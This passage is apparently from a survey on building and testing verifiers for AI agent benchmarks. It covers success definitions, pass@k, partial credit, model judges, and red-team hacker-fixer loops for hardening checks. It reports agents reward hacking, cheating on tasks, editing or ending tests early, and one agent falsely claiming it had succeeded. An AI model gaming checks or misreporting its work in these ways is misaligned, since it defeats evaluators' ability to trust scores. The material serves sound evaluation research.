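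Asking a model afterwards doesn't establish whether it knowingly broke a rule. Kouremetis and colleagues report that when AISI asked models about their cheating, the models acknowledged less than half the time that it was not permitted. A model that denies breaking a rule may have misunderstood the task, or its answer may not accurately explain why it acted as it did. Breaking a rule stated explicitly in the instructions is better evidence, especially if the agent mentions the rule first.

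NIST argues that the validity of a score depends only on the evaluator's intent. If so, counting only violations can miss many unearned passes. On SWE-bench Pro, 1.9 per cent of GPT-5.1 Codex's passes involved violations, but another 27.9 per cent were unearned for other reasons. In total, 29.8 per cent of its passes were unearned, compared with 70.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4.2 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

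That total may be somewhat too high. The unearned label also covers agents that edited files well outside the task's scope, which Luo and colleagues describe as a sign of poor discipline but not enough by itself to establish an unearned pass. In another case, an agent wrote all seven requested tests, and they worked, but it put them in a new file when the rubric required an existing one. If the instruction named the existing file, the agent made a mistake that the verifier should have caught. Otherwise, the agent did what it was asked, and the task's author was at fault.

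## How can success be defined strictly enough to check?

A vague request such as "Report the March sales" fails Bercovich's two-expert test. The writer of the invented sales task has to decide four things to make the request strict enough for a program to check.

| What to settle | In the sales task | What the verifier examines |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable outcomes | The ledger's figures for the four regions, in any row order, with or without decimals | report.csv, after converting the figures to plain numbers |
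| What must change | report.csv doesn't exist at the start and exists at the end | The folder before and after the attempt |
| What must stay the same | The ledger, the tracker and the policy document | Copies saved before the attempt |
| Forbidden actions | Opening the file of expected figures | The harness's record of the agent's actions |

The instruction for AM-Bench's full sales task specifies similar points. The agent must submit through one tool, which creates two named files, and may make no other final write. It must not use tools that expose credentials or protected profiles.

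The safeguard in the second row of the table stops an agent from passing by doing nothing. *Davinci-Tool* (2026), a method for generating tool-use tasks, runs the checks for a required change on the starting state. If they already pass, it revises the task so that the agent must act. When the right response is to change nothing, as when a refund is forbidden, the task author can require another visible act, such as a message refusing the request.

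Defining what must stay the same is harder than defining what must change. *Task-State Governance* (2026) pairs each required change with checks that named fields still show their old values, but these checks miss damage to anything that isn't named. An agent on a shopping site might add an extra item to the basket or enrol the customer in a service. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) points out that a rubric can't list every such mistake in advance, and uses a separate review of the trajectory to find them. If the verifier can see the whole environment, the task author can instead list what may change, such as report.csv and a scratch folder, and fail any other change.

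### Completion and compliance

In AM-Bench, Huang and colleagues score completion and compliance as 0 or 1 for each run and multiply them:

success = completion × compliance

In the sales task, completion covers the first two rows of the table and compliance covers the last two. A correct report scores 1 × 1 = 1 if the agent followed the rules and 1 × 0 = 0 if it also altered the ledger. An agent that changed nothing and wrote no report scores 0 × 1 = 0.

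Two AM-Bench runs on a task about directory permissions show the two kinds of failure. In one, DeepSeek V4 Flash used four of the five required tools but never ran the one that validates the permissions, so it failed on completion. In the other, it finished the procedure but also opened a private user profile and an audit file, so it failed on compliance.

Evaluators have to multiply the two scores for each run, because the success rate can't be calculated from the averages. When AM-Bench's instructions left out the constraints, the product of the two averages was 3.6 per cent, but no run scored 1 on both.

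### One final state or a complete acceptance set

Many benchmarks, including τ-bench, define success as a single final state, which the agent can reach by any route. This works when the task has one correct result, such as a particular booking in a database. It would work badly for the sales report if the agent's file had to match the author's byte for byte, because a report with the regions in another order would fail.

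Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, instead write a complete acceptance set for each of the 191 tasks in TAE-Bench, whose materials include documents, spreadsheets, images and audio. Their verifier C follows this rule:

C(y, s) = 1 if (y, s) ∈ A, and 0 otherwise

Here y is what the agent submits, s is the final state of the environment and A is the acceptance set. A covers the required answers, files and state, and whatever the agent has to preserve. For a spreadsheet task, the verifier checks the cells the agent should have edited, the regions it should have left alone and the charts it should have kept.

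The author can't list every member of A, so the definition must be a set of rules that any correct outcome satisfies. For the sales report, one rule can accept every row order and number format. The rules are harder to write for a task with several defensible answers. The equation describes only what the verifier should do, and the verifier program may still contain mistakes.

To check that a task is solvable, Liu, Tan and colleagues run a reference solution using only the materials the agent will receive. They record its intermediate results, confirm that it could obtain the information it needed, and require it to end with C = 1. This can expose a reference solution that relies on knowledge only its author has, which *FACET*'s trial runs cannot do. For factual questions, they also derive the expected answer independently, using verified facts and the task's rules, which can expose an error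 in the reference solution.

*Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) describes a similar procedure for generated command-line tasks. The procedure accepts a task only if the reference solution passes every stage in a fresh container without a network connection. It also tells the AI agent that writes the checks to make them fail if someone skips the key step of a stage, but it doesn't reject tasks whose checks don't do this. In the sales task, the key step is choosing the ledger, so a report built from the tracker should fail, but it would pass under the 10 per cent tolerance.

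### Leaving out tasks without a verifier

Some tasks in a benchmark may have no reliable definition of success. *Beyond Task Completion* (Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, 2026) gives credit only for tasks with an explicit expected output or a custom verifier. It lists the other tasks separately and never counts an answer as correct just because it is long or plausible.

EvolveTool-Bench tests agents that write their own tools and reuse them in later tasks. It has 99 tasks in nine sessions of 11. One session was excluded because its verifiers were unfinished, as were 24 warm-up tasks that were never meant to be graded. Of the remaining 64 tasks, 51 (80 per cent) had a usable verifier.

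The policy keeps guesses about success out of the score, but it also changes the mix of tasks being scored. All eight tasks that return to an earlier capability had a verifier, compared with nine of the 16 that test edge cases and four of the eight that combine several tools. If the tasks without a verifier are harder than the rest, an agent's score will overstate its performance on the whole benchmark.

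A strict verifier can still check the wrong thing. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy tested 222 tools, written by agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5, on new inputs. Of these, 215 failed every test, although the agents had completed about a third of the verified tasks. The verifiers had checked the answers to particular tasks, not the tools. A benchmark meant to measure tool-building needs to include the tools' behaviour in its criteria for success.

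### Success over repeated attempts

An agent that meets the definition once may fail on its next attempt. Suppose it attempts one task k times, each attempt is independent and the chance of success is always p. Then:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

chance of success every time = p^k

If an agent has a probability p = 0.8 of succeeding on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k = 4 attempts is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8 per cent. The chance that all four succeed is 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent. Evaluators call the first measure pass@k and the second pass^k, which τ-bench reports. Anthropic recommends pass@k where one success is enough and pass^k for agents that serve customers, who expect the right result every time. In practice, pass@k is useful only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded.

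These formulas apply to one task and can give very wrong results when applied to a benchmark's average success rate. Huang and colleagues compare an agent that succeeds once in three attempts on every task with one that succeeds every time on a third of the tasks and never on the rest. Both agents average 33 per cent. The first has a pass@3 of 100 per cent and a pass^3 of zero, while the second scores 33 per cent on both measures.

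Real results lie between these extremes. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 passed 69 per cent of single attempts. For four attempts at that rate, the formulas give a 99 per cent chance of at least one success and a 23 per cent chance of success every time. The measured values were 84 and 50 per cent. The agent evidently passed some tasks almost every time and failed others almost every time.

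Evaluators should therefore calculate the measures for each task and then average them. Huang and colleagues estimate pass^k as the share of all possible groups of k attempts at a task that contain only successes. If an agent succeeds in six of eight attempts, 15 of the 70 possible groups of four contain only successes, so pass^4 is 21 per cent. Every group contains at least one success, so pass@4 is 100 per cent.

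The choice of measure can change which model looks best. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave agents 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 had the highest share of tasks solved at least once (pass@20), at 93.9 per cent, but it solved only 17.6 per cent of tasks on all 20 attempts (pass^20). Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.5 per cent. GPT-6 Astra came second on pass^20, although it was fifth on single attempts.

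A model's consistency also depends on the tasks. In *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark of data-science tasks, GPT-6 Astra's pass@k and pass^k were nearly equal on questions with a yes-or-no verdict. In *FinancialAuditBench*, GPT-6 Astra passed 44 per cent of single attempts but only 18 per cent of tasks on all four attempts (pass^4). GPT-5.6 Sol had the same single-attempt rate but passed 23 per cent of tasks on all four.

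### Partial credit and hard gates

So far, each attempt has been either a pass or a failure. Long tasks have many requirements, and a rubric can combine them in several ways. Suppose the sales task asks for a full report and the rubric has 25 equally weighted items. One checks the regional figures, and the other 24 check the title, charts, explanations and so on. The table shows the score, in per cent, for a report with a single error.

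| Scoring rule | Wrong regional figures | Missing title |
|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted partial credit | 96 | 96 |
| Partial credit with a gate on the figures | 0 | 96 |
| Partial credit, capped at 60 if the figures are wrong | 60 | 96 |

Under weighted credit, a report whose figures are wrong still scores 96 per cent, because each item is worth only 4 per cent. A high pass mark doesn't solve this. *DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets a pass mark of 90 points out of 100 for individual subtasks in its multi-stage projects, and the report would pass unless a separate rule caught the error. A hard gate is one such rule, which withholds all credit unless a specified fact holds.

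Gates are easiest to justify when one mistake makes the rest of the work useless. *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) tests whether models recognise the real problem in a professional situation, for example that a short deadline on a takeover offer reveals something about what the buyer thinks the company is worth. An answer that misses any core criterion scores zero. The best of 16 models passed this gate on 27.9 per cent of tasks. Answers that scored zero still met about half of the other criteria, so without the gate a model could earn substantial credit for work on the wrong problem.

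But partial credit can separate agents that rarely finish a task. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 100 programming tasks. Four earned full credit on only 1.0 to 3.8 per cent of their runs, which makes them hard to tell apart. With partial credit, they scored between 32.2 and 40.0 per cent, and Gemini 3.8 Flash was clearly ahead of the other three. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a desktop benchmark whose tasks average more than 250 steps, replaced its predecessor's pass-or-fail scoring with partial credit.

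A partial-credit score is easy to mistake for the share of work that is ready to use. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3 per cent in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* but earned full credit on only 26.6 per cent of its runs. *CAP* (2026), a benchmark of browser tasks, reports both the average partial score and the share of perfect attempts.

Partial credit can also reward doing nothing. In some tasks from *Anchor* (2026), the agent has to repair a broken plan while changing it as little as possible. An agent that leaves the plan alone would earn credit for keeping changes to a minimum, so *Anchor* gives zero whenever the broken plan is still there.

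Benchmarks differ in how many of their criteria an attempt must meet to pass. *ShellBench* (2026), which covers everyday tasks, passes an attempt only if it meets every criterion for correctness and safety. Some of these criteria check that the answer names the files the agent used, so an agent can fail by omitting a file name from otherwise correct work. *sudo L7* (2026), a set of 60 open-ended programming tasks, ranks its 1,287 criteria by severity and uses only the 374 in the top two levels to decide whether an attempt passes. More than half of those 374 concern something other than working code, such as whether the agent gave an honest account of what it did.

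Vrdoljak and colleagues use two levels of strictness. A run that fails a gate, such as the requirement to leave the project's own tests untouched, scores zero. A run that fails what they call a blocker has its score capped, for example at 60 per cent. Gates reduced 2.3 per cent of runs to zero and blockers capped 7.8 per cent. Together they lowered the overall score of Claude Opus 5.5 by 3.7 points but did not change the ranking of the models. *PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for presentation work, uses softer gates, so an agent that adds the right shape in the wrong place still gets some credit.

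A gate is fair only if it enforces something the task asked for. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that computes the right values but saves them in result.csv when the verifier expects results.csv. If the instruction never gave the file name, a score of zero misrepresents the agent's work. For the sales report, the instruction justifies a gate on the regional figures, but it would have to ask for a title before a gate could fairly require one.

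### When should the route count?

Most guidance recommends judging the outcome, not how the agent reached it. Anthropic found that requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls made tests brittle, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers didn't expect. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* contains similar advice for complex tasks. Bercovich argues that a task shouldn't require one text editor when another would do, and accepts restrictions on the process only to guard against cheating, which the outcome alone may not reveal.

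Rules and required procedures are another exception, and they matter most in regulated work. *CXBench* (2026) tests agents in customer service. On a banking task, its outcome check passes if the agent files a dispute about the right transaction with the right details. That check can't show whether the agent first made the required disclosures, and a customer who never heard them is worse off even if the dispute is filed correctly. *CXBench* therefore covers the disclosures with a separate process verdict.

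Some broken procedures matter less. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined trajectories from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, for violations that outcome scoring misses. In 128 of 140 Claude trajectories, the agent sent the customer a message and called a tool in the same turn, which the rules forbid. In 11 instances, an agent did a sum itself instead of using the required calculator. If these violations counted as failures, nearly all the Claude trajectories would fail for something that may have made no difference to the customer. A benchmark of rule-following should count them, but one that measures whether agents resolve customers' problems could report them separately.

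*AGIBenchmark* (2026) divides results into four groups: full success, goal reached with a process violation, goal reached without enough evidence, and goal not reached. It applies the process check to only 19 of its 24 task families, because the other five set no process rules. It applies the evidence check to all 24, because an agent can reach a correct final state without its own observations supporting it.

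In the sales task, a report based on the tracker would belong in the last group. A correct report would count as a process violation if the agent had altered the ledger, and would lack evidence if the agent had guessed the figures without opening the ledger. The copied report would be a process violation if the instruction forbade opening the file of expected figures. Otherwise it would lack evidence, because the agent never consulted the ledger.

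## Who should write the verifier, and should it be a program or a model?

Before putting a hard gate on the regional figures in the hypothetical sales report, whoever writes the verifier has to know that a wrong figure makes the report useless. A programmer who has never worked in finance may not know this.

### What a domain expert adds

A domain expert knows which errors make a piece of work useless, which alternatives a professional would accept, and which evidence shows whether the work is right. For the sales report, an accountant could say that one wrong region makes the report useless, that figures rounded to the nearest dollar are fine, and that any dispute should be settled by checking the ledger.

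*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 250 experts helped turn this kind of knowledge into code for a benchmark of professional work. An expert submits a project they have already completed, often over days or weeks, and specifies the input files, the software, the expected deliverable and how to evaluate it. Reviewers accept the proposal or send it back. Engineers then write the verifier and try out the task, returning it to the expert if they find a gap. Finally, a committee of experts checks that the reference output is correct, that the verifier's tolerances are neither too narrow nor too generous, and that the agent has enough information.

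In one set of tasks, the agent has to produce the instructions that guide a computer-controlled cutting machine. The same verifier scores all 18 workpieces in the set, in these steps:

1. It uses PowerMill, a program for planning such cuts, to check the tool's path for collisions and gouges (cuts into material that should remain). If it finds any, the score is zero.
2. It simulates the cutting to get the shape of the finished part.
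3. It samples 10,000 points on the surface and measures how far they are from a reference shape that the agent can't see.

The score is then

score = 0.70 × a + 0.30 × b

where a is the share of points within 0.3 mm of the reference and b is the share within 2.0 mm. If 80 per cent of the points are within 0.3 mm and 98 per cent are within 2.0 mm, the score is 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.98 = 0.854. A part that is 1 mm off everywhere scores 0.30. A perfectly shaped part scores zero if the tool would have hit something on the way.

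A programmer working alone could have written the distance calculation, but the choices around it depend on knowing the trade. The gate exists because a collision can wreck the part or the machine. Any safe path that produces the right shape can earn full marks, because the verifier doesn't compare the agent's instructions with the expert's. The expert also chose the weights, which reward a close fit more than a rough one. Another workshop might choose differently, since some parts need a much closer fit than 0.3 mm and the formula ignores cutting time.

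Tight tolerances can also separate real results from plausible ones. In an injection moulding task, the agent has to run a simulation and report pressures, forces and times, and the verifier accepts each value only if it is within 1 per cent of a hidden reference. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 set up the simulation correctly but estimated some of the values instead of taking them from completed results, and it scored 0.476.

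### Who turns the criteria into code?

In *AgencyBench* (2026), a benchmark of long agent tasks, experts write their own scoring scripts, and a separate panel of four experts must approve every task unanimously. Having experts write the scripts is practical here because the benchmark's 20 experts are AI researchers, AI practitioners and software developers. A machinist or a radiologist would usually need an engineer's help, and the engineer may misunderstand a criterion, so it helps if the experts review the finished verifier as well as the original proposal. For TAE-Bench, Liu, Tan and colleagues let AI help with organisation and implementation, but people define the acceptance set and verify the facts.

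Other benchmarks rely much less on practising experts. A small team of trained annotators produced about 90 per cent of the tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*, including the verifiers. They learned each field from video tutorials, official documentation and the software itself. Interviews with practitioners produced good ideas but were too expensive to do at scale. Questionnaires were cheap but produced few usable tasks, because respondents misjudged how complex a task should be and rarely supplied missing details later. Expertise is therefore hard to use unless someone also knows how to build a benchmark task.

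### The case for each kind of verifier

*Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a Scale AI study, compares programs with model judges. The table combines its main points with those of Sun and colleagues.

| | Program | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Gives the same output the same score | Can score identical outputs differently, and may change when its developer updates the model |
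| Coverage | Checks only what its author anticipated | Can also assess layout, reasoning and visual quality |
| Cost | Takes work to write for each task but is cheap to run | Needs less code for each task but has to run a model for every verdict |
| Typical errors | Rejects valid work in an unexpected form, and misses errors that no check covers | Gives credit for work that it couldn't verify |

Programs work best when the outcome is a set of values in a file or database. WorkArena, a benchmark of office workflows, checks specific database records, and Dong and colleagues found no wrong verdicts among 24 of its recorded failures. Sun and colleagues point out that anyone who has the agent's saved output can rerun a program at no model cost. They worry that a new version of a model judge could change the ranking of agents without anyone noticing, and that a general question about whether work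 looks right is too vague to separate correct work from nearly correct work. Their reviewers reject any task whose only proposed verifier is such a question. Programs grade 93.2 per cent of the task types in their published collection, and model judges are involved in grading the other 6.8 per cent.

A model judge is easiest to justify when no program can capture what a competent person would see. Sun and colleagues use judges for rendered scenes, music production and animation. Judges can also handle harmless variation in an answer. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), which tested how often judges and programs agree with experts, gives an example from WebArena. The task asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent answered in a full sentence that the closest park to Portland is Acadia National Park, and WebArena's program rejected the answer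 because it accepted only the park's name.

### How accurate are model judges?

Lù and colleagues had six experts label 1,302 trajectories from five web benchmarks as successes or failures. They then measured the precision and recall of 12 judges. Precision is the share of passed attempts that really succeeded, so false passes lower it. Recall is the share of real successes that the verifier passed, so false failures lower it.

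The most precise judge, based on GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8 per cent, so about three in ten of the attempts it passed were failures. Its recall was 83.1 per cent. The benchmarks' own programs had a precision of 83.8 per cent but a recall of 55.9 per cent, so they marked almost half of the successful attempts as failures.

These errors affected some agents more than others. The table shows the percentage of WebArena tasks that each agent completed, according to the experts, the GPT-4o judge and the benchmark's programs.

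| Model behind the agent | Experts (%) | GPT-4o judge (%) | Programs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1 | 64.1 | 30.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.3 | 50.0 | 25.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3 | 52.6 | 29.5 |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4 | 27.6 | 18.4 |

The judge scored every agent too high, by 19.3 points for Qwen2.5-VL but only 7.7 for GPT-4o. It therefore ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, while the experts ranked GPT-4o higher. The programs also ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, but because they scored GPT-4o much more strictly.

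Many of the judge's errors came from relying on what the agent wrote. In one attempt, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter, then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. The judge also missed details of the instruction. One user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the basket but never bought it, and the judge passed the attempt.

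Those judges used models from 2024 and early 2025, and judges using newer models have done better. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, tested six judging methods with five models on 931 attempts to use Android apps. The best combination, a simple method with Gemini 3 Flash, gave the right verdict on 90.9 per cent of attempts. This figure counts both correct passes and correct failures, so it isn't directly comparable with the 69.8 per cent precision of the GPT-4o judge. The human annotators initially agreed on 88.4 per cent of attempts and settled the rest by discussion, which suggests that some attempts were hard even for people to judge.

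Elaborate methods were little better than a simple one that gives the judge the instruction, the agent's actions and 48 screenshots from the whole attempt. With GPT-5-mini, the simple method used about 3,500 tokens per attempt, compared with 21,900 for a more complex method that was no more accurate. Among the four stronger methods, the choice of model explained 49 per cent of the variation in accuracy and the choice of method 11 per cent. On the hardest cases, one model mostly rejected successful attempts and another mostly accepted failed ones, so two benchmarks with similarly accurate judges could err in opposite directions. Wang, Gu and colleagues also warn that a judge that is wrong on 10 to 15 per cent of attempts can substantially change the ranking of agents.

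Researchers can also use a judge and a set of programs to check each other. In *Back to Basics* (2026), a paper on web agents, the two agreed on 93.1 per cent of 3,689 attempts, with a kappa of 0.85. Agreement alone doesn't show that either is right, so the researchers had a person label 120 attempts from an earlier version of the tasks without seeing either verdict. They deliberately included many attempts on which the judge and the programs disagreed. After a later review of every task, they corrected more of the programs and removed seven tasks.

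Judges seem to do best on narrow questions. *OSWorld 2.0* uses them only for yes-or-no items on a checklist. On three sample outcomes from each of 20 tasks, four judge models agreed with human annotators on 93.0 to 98.5 per cent of these items. The developers accept a judge's instructions only if those instructions give consistently accurate results on labelled examples, so a judge without this preparation may do worse. Small error rates also add up. If an attempt has to pass ten items and the judge has an independent 98.5 per cent chance of being right on each, the chance that all ten verdicts are right is 0.985¹⁰, or about 86 per cent.

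Terminal-Bench sets a stricter standard for its third version. According to Bercovich, it allows a model judge only in rare cases, and only if the author can show that the judge essentially never makes a mistake, for example by having several different models judge the same work and always reach the same verdict. None of the judges described above comes close to that accuracy. Models can also agree on a wrong verdict, for example if they all believe a false statement by the agent or all receive a document with its charts missing.

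### Scale AI's tests of judges and generated programs

Missing charts caused this kind of trouble in the Scale AI study, published in September 2026. Shi and colleagues gave a model judge a financial memo they knew to be perfect, and the judge scored it 0.5. The software that prepared the memo had extracted the text and tables but left out the charts. The judge still marked the items about the charts as correct, while stating that it could not verify the data. The study doesn't explain where the memo lost its points. Once a vision model described the charts to the judge, the score rose to 0.98. The judge could then also catch a real error in another model's work, a bar that showed a gain where there had been a loss.

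They also gave the judge three identical copies of one output, and it returned scores of 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175. A program gave all three copies the same score. The differences between the judge's scores might average out over hundreds of tasks, but they could determine whether a single attempt passes.

Programs had a different problem in that they could pass a document with a serious error. Scale AI had used coding models to generate 603 verifiers, all of which gave the reference answer full marks. For 38 tasks, Shi and colleagues then changed the most important number in the finished document, an error that would make it useless in practice. None of the 38 programs failed the corrupted document, and 25 still gave it full marks. The other 13 detected the error, but it had so little weight in the average that the score fell by only 0.4 to 10.7 per cent.

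The 25 programs need a check that detects the wrong number, while the 13 already have one and need a hard gate. Both repairs require knowing which number matters most, and a domain expert could help with that.

Scale AI sells evaluation services and recommends its own method, and the 38 tasks come from its own training data. Shi and colleagues don't report how expert-written programs or the model judge would have done on the corrupted documents. The test therefore shows that these generated programs were inadequate, but not that either alternative is better.

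In another of their results, programs and the judge graded the same outputs and agreed on 99.5 per cent of the items that the judge had passed. This figure is less reassuring than it sounds because it leaves out the items that the judge failed. A program that passed everything would have scored 100 per cent.

### Combining experts, programs and judges

In Scale AI's method, people who know the work first write a rubric. Developers then write code to check every item that a program can check accurately. A model judges the rest, once a human expert has confirmed that it has access to everything it needs. Before developers use a new program, they run it on a defective document and confirm that the score drops.

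Rewriting a rubric as code can also reveal faults in the rubric. On one task, an agent had to clean a dataset and present the results in a spreadsheet, a report and a slide deck. The rubric scored the same figures in all three, so a single answer earned credit several times. It also mainly checked whether the figures matched the expected files. Shi and colleagues merged the repeated items and had the verifier recompute the results from what the agent submitted.

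For the sales report, an accountant would write the criteria, and a program would compare the four regional figures with the ledger and fail the report if any was wrong. If the task also asked for a written summary, a model judge could decide whether the summary described the figures fairly. Only the program would check the figures, so a report based on the tracker would fail even if its summary was well written.

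Agents' Last Exam restricts its judges in a similar way. Task authors write narrow yes-or-no questions based on mistakes that agents made in trial runs, and a program combines the answers into a score. In one task, the agent must simplify a detailed 3D model. The judge checks whether the main outlines survive and whether the agent simplified the model or just resubmitted the original. Without the last check, an agent could do well on the others by changing nothing.

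In *OSWorld 2.0*, model judges account for 11.53 per cent of the total score and at most half of the score on any task. Even if the judges got every item wrong, the average partial-credit score would change by no more than about 11.5 points. The benchmark's main measure, the share of tasks completed in full, is less protected because one wrong verdict can decide whether a task counts as complete. Dong and colleagues add that every extra judge has to be validated.

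### What "expert-designed" does not guarantee

Experts also make mistakes when they write tasks and rubrics. For *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of work in consulting, banking and law, 256 experts with an average of 12.9 years' experience wrote and reviewed the tasks. Experts who had not written or reviewed the tasks then did 96 of them from scratch. This revealed minor problems in the instruction, the rubric or the accompanying data for about 10 per cent of the 96.

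Expert review can also show that the first draft of a rubric needs a lot of work. For *OfficeTown* (2026), 71 experts examined 32,274 rubric criteria and recommended 3,842 edits, removals, merges or splits, or about 12 for every 100 criteria. Not every recommendation points to an error, since a merge may only remove repetition. The count also doesn't measure how many errors remained after the review.

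The label can cover tasks at very different stages of checking. Of the 1,490 tasks that Sun and colleagues count in Agents' Last Exam, 323 were still waiting for quality control when the paper appeared. Knowing a profession also doesn't teach someone how an agent might get around a verifier. Luo and colleagues' audit found violations in this benchmark too, even though experts had designed and reviewed it. Finding and closing such routes takes deliberate attacks and repairs, which require different skills from those of the profession.

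There is little direct evidence that expert-designed verifiers are more accurate than generated ones. Scale AI's corruption test comes closest, but it has no expert-written programs for comparison. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that tasks proposed by a language model often had unrealistic files and failed to anticipate other valid solutions, but this is an observation about whole tasks, not a measurement of verifiers. Human authorship does not guarantee accuracy either, since the programs that Lù and colleagues tested came from established benchmarks and still marked almost half of the successful attempts as failures.

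A fair comparison would have experts, trained annotators and a coding model each write a verifier for the same tasks. Independent professionals would then label a set of outputs that included ordinary attempts, unusual but valid solutions and documents with one serious error. Counting each verifier's false passes and false failures on that set would show how much accuracy the experts add and whether the improvement is worth the cost.

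## How are verifiers tested and repaired before agents are scored?

A verifier's author can find many of its errors before release by testing it on work already known to be good or bad. The verifier has an error if it fails good work or passes bad work.

### The checks before release

Testing starts with the reference solution, because a failure in any later check means little if the task can't be solved. The remaining checks take progressively more resources and become less predictable.

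| Check | In the invented sales task | Error it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Run the reference solution | The author's script must pass | A broken environment, or a verifier that rejects the author's own answer |
| Run an agent that does nothing | An empty folder must fail | A verifier that passes an untouched environment |
| Submit damaged work | A report with the tracker's $370,000 for the South must fail | A missing or weak check |
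| Submit a valid alternative | The right figures in another row order must pass | A verifier that accepts only the author's version |
| Have an agent try to cheat | The agent must find no way to pass without the ledger | Exposed answers, a weak trust boundary or loose checks that the author overlooked |
| Read ordinary trajectories | A reader must agree with the verdicts | Unclear instructions, unforeseen solutions and unearned passes |

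*Anchor*, whose tasks use the business software Odoo, runs the first two checks automatically. The reference solution earned full marks on all 300 tasks, and the verifier also runs on each starting environment without an agent.

*Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) tests its verifiers with constant and random outputs as well as an untouched environment, and the verifiers must reject them all. Testing with a constant output would have exposed the KernelBench task that a program could pass by always returning zero. *AgenticVBench* (2026), a video-editing benchmark, submits both correct and adversarial work, partly to confirm that worthless work scores zero.

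Terminal-Bench now runs a cheating agent on every task, alongside the reference solution and an ordinary strong agent. *OSWorld 2.0* looks for ways to cheat through manual review, hostile tests written by coding agents, and inspection of trial runs. In one of its examples, a task asks for the shortest walking route, but a driving route can pass if the verifier checks only the places along the way.

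Trial runs by several strong agents also reveal solutions that the task's author didn't expect, which is why *OSWorld 2.0* does these runs last. Human review remains slow. For *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, two authors each spent about 32 hours independently checking every task.

### Why a passing reference solution proves little

A passing reference solution shows only that the verifier accepts one correct answer, not that it rejects wrong answers or accepts other correct ones.

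In *GameLogicBench*, Che, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured how many wrong answers such a check can miss. In each task, an agent programs one rule of a video game, such as letting a character climb low steps from any direction but not tall ones. They accept a task only if its verifier passes a correct solution and an alternative that behaves the same way. The verifier must also fail a naive solution with common mistakes and a series of damaged versions, each with one required capability removed.

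When first tested with damaged versions, the verifiers for 36 tasks passed 127 of 666 (19 per cent), which revealed 24 missing checks in 19 of the tasks. The repaired verifiers still passed the correct solutions.

The repairs had little effect on agents' results. In runs by nine models, only three verdicts changed from pass to fail. A missing check affects a score only if an agent makes the corresponding mistake, and the damaged versions contain mistakes that the benchmark's developers thought of.

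Damaged versions can also help researchers choose between verifier designs. The full verifier checks the game at every step of the simulation. When Che and colleagues had it check only the final state, 236 damaged versions passed, as did 64 of 488 agent submissions that the full verifier had failed.

Testing a verifier with only a reference solution can also miss false failures. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, an AI agent repeatedly tightened KernelBench's verifier, and the researchers tested each change only with the reference solution. One change blocked the standard PyTorch function for loading custom graphics code, which the task's instructions use as an example. The reference solution didn't need that function, so it still passed. Because of this and another overly strict change, the final verifier rejected every honest attempt by both models tested.

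### How verifier separation works

Zeng and colleagues automated moving each verifier into its own container, which receives only the outputs the task requires. They run the reference solution in a disposable container and compare the files before and after. They use the changed files and the paths named in the tests to decide what to copy into the verifier's container, which is newly built from the original environment.

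The initial list is broad and usually includes the agent's whole working folder, because leaving out a necessary file would make honest work fail. But a broad list also includes more files that an agent could misuse, so later repairs can narrow it.

Harbor, a framework for running agent tasks, has a setting for separate verifiers and documents their limits. A separate verifier can check only files copied from the agent's container, not running programs or anything else in the container. Bercovich's Windows XP task, whose verifier checks the screen of a running virtual machine, would therefore need a different check to use this setting.

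A separate container also isn't enough when the verifier has to run the agent's code. KernelBench must run each submitted kernel to measure its speed, so Zeng and colleagues moved the timing into a process that the submitted code doesn't control.

### The hacker-fixer loop

Separation leaves errors in the checks themselves. To find and repair these, Zeng and colleagues use a loop of AI agents:

1. The hacker, an agent told to pass without doing the task, gets up to three attempts. It can read the verifier's code and the list of copied files. If it passes, a model judge decides whether it cheated or solved the task properly.
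2. The fixer, another agent, examines the successful attack and some legitimate solutions, then proposes a repair. It may change the environment, the verifier or the list of copied files, but not the instruction.
3. A reviewer rejects the repair if it removes a real check without an adequate replacement, hides the tests or changes what counts as completing the task.
4. The repaired verifier grades every saved legitimate solution again, and all of them must pass.
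5. A fresh agent, which has seen neither the reference solution nor the verifier's code, attempts the original task and must pass.

If a repair fails any of these checks, the fixer receives the reason and tries again. Once a repair passes, the hacker attacks the new version. The loop runs for at most 15 rounds and can end earlier if the hacker stops finding exploits.

A task to fix a bug in Astropy, an astronomy library, shows why a verifier may need more than one repair. After separation, the verifier still received the agent's whole working folder, including tests that the agent could have changed. The fixer changed this so that the verifier received only the file being repaired and used its own tests. The hacker then disabled a comparison function that those tests used from another library, and the fixer replaced it. In later attacks, the hacker invented answers for the test cases or ended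 the tests early, and each attack led to another repair.

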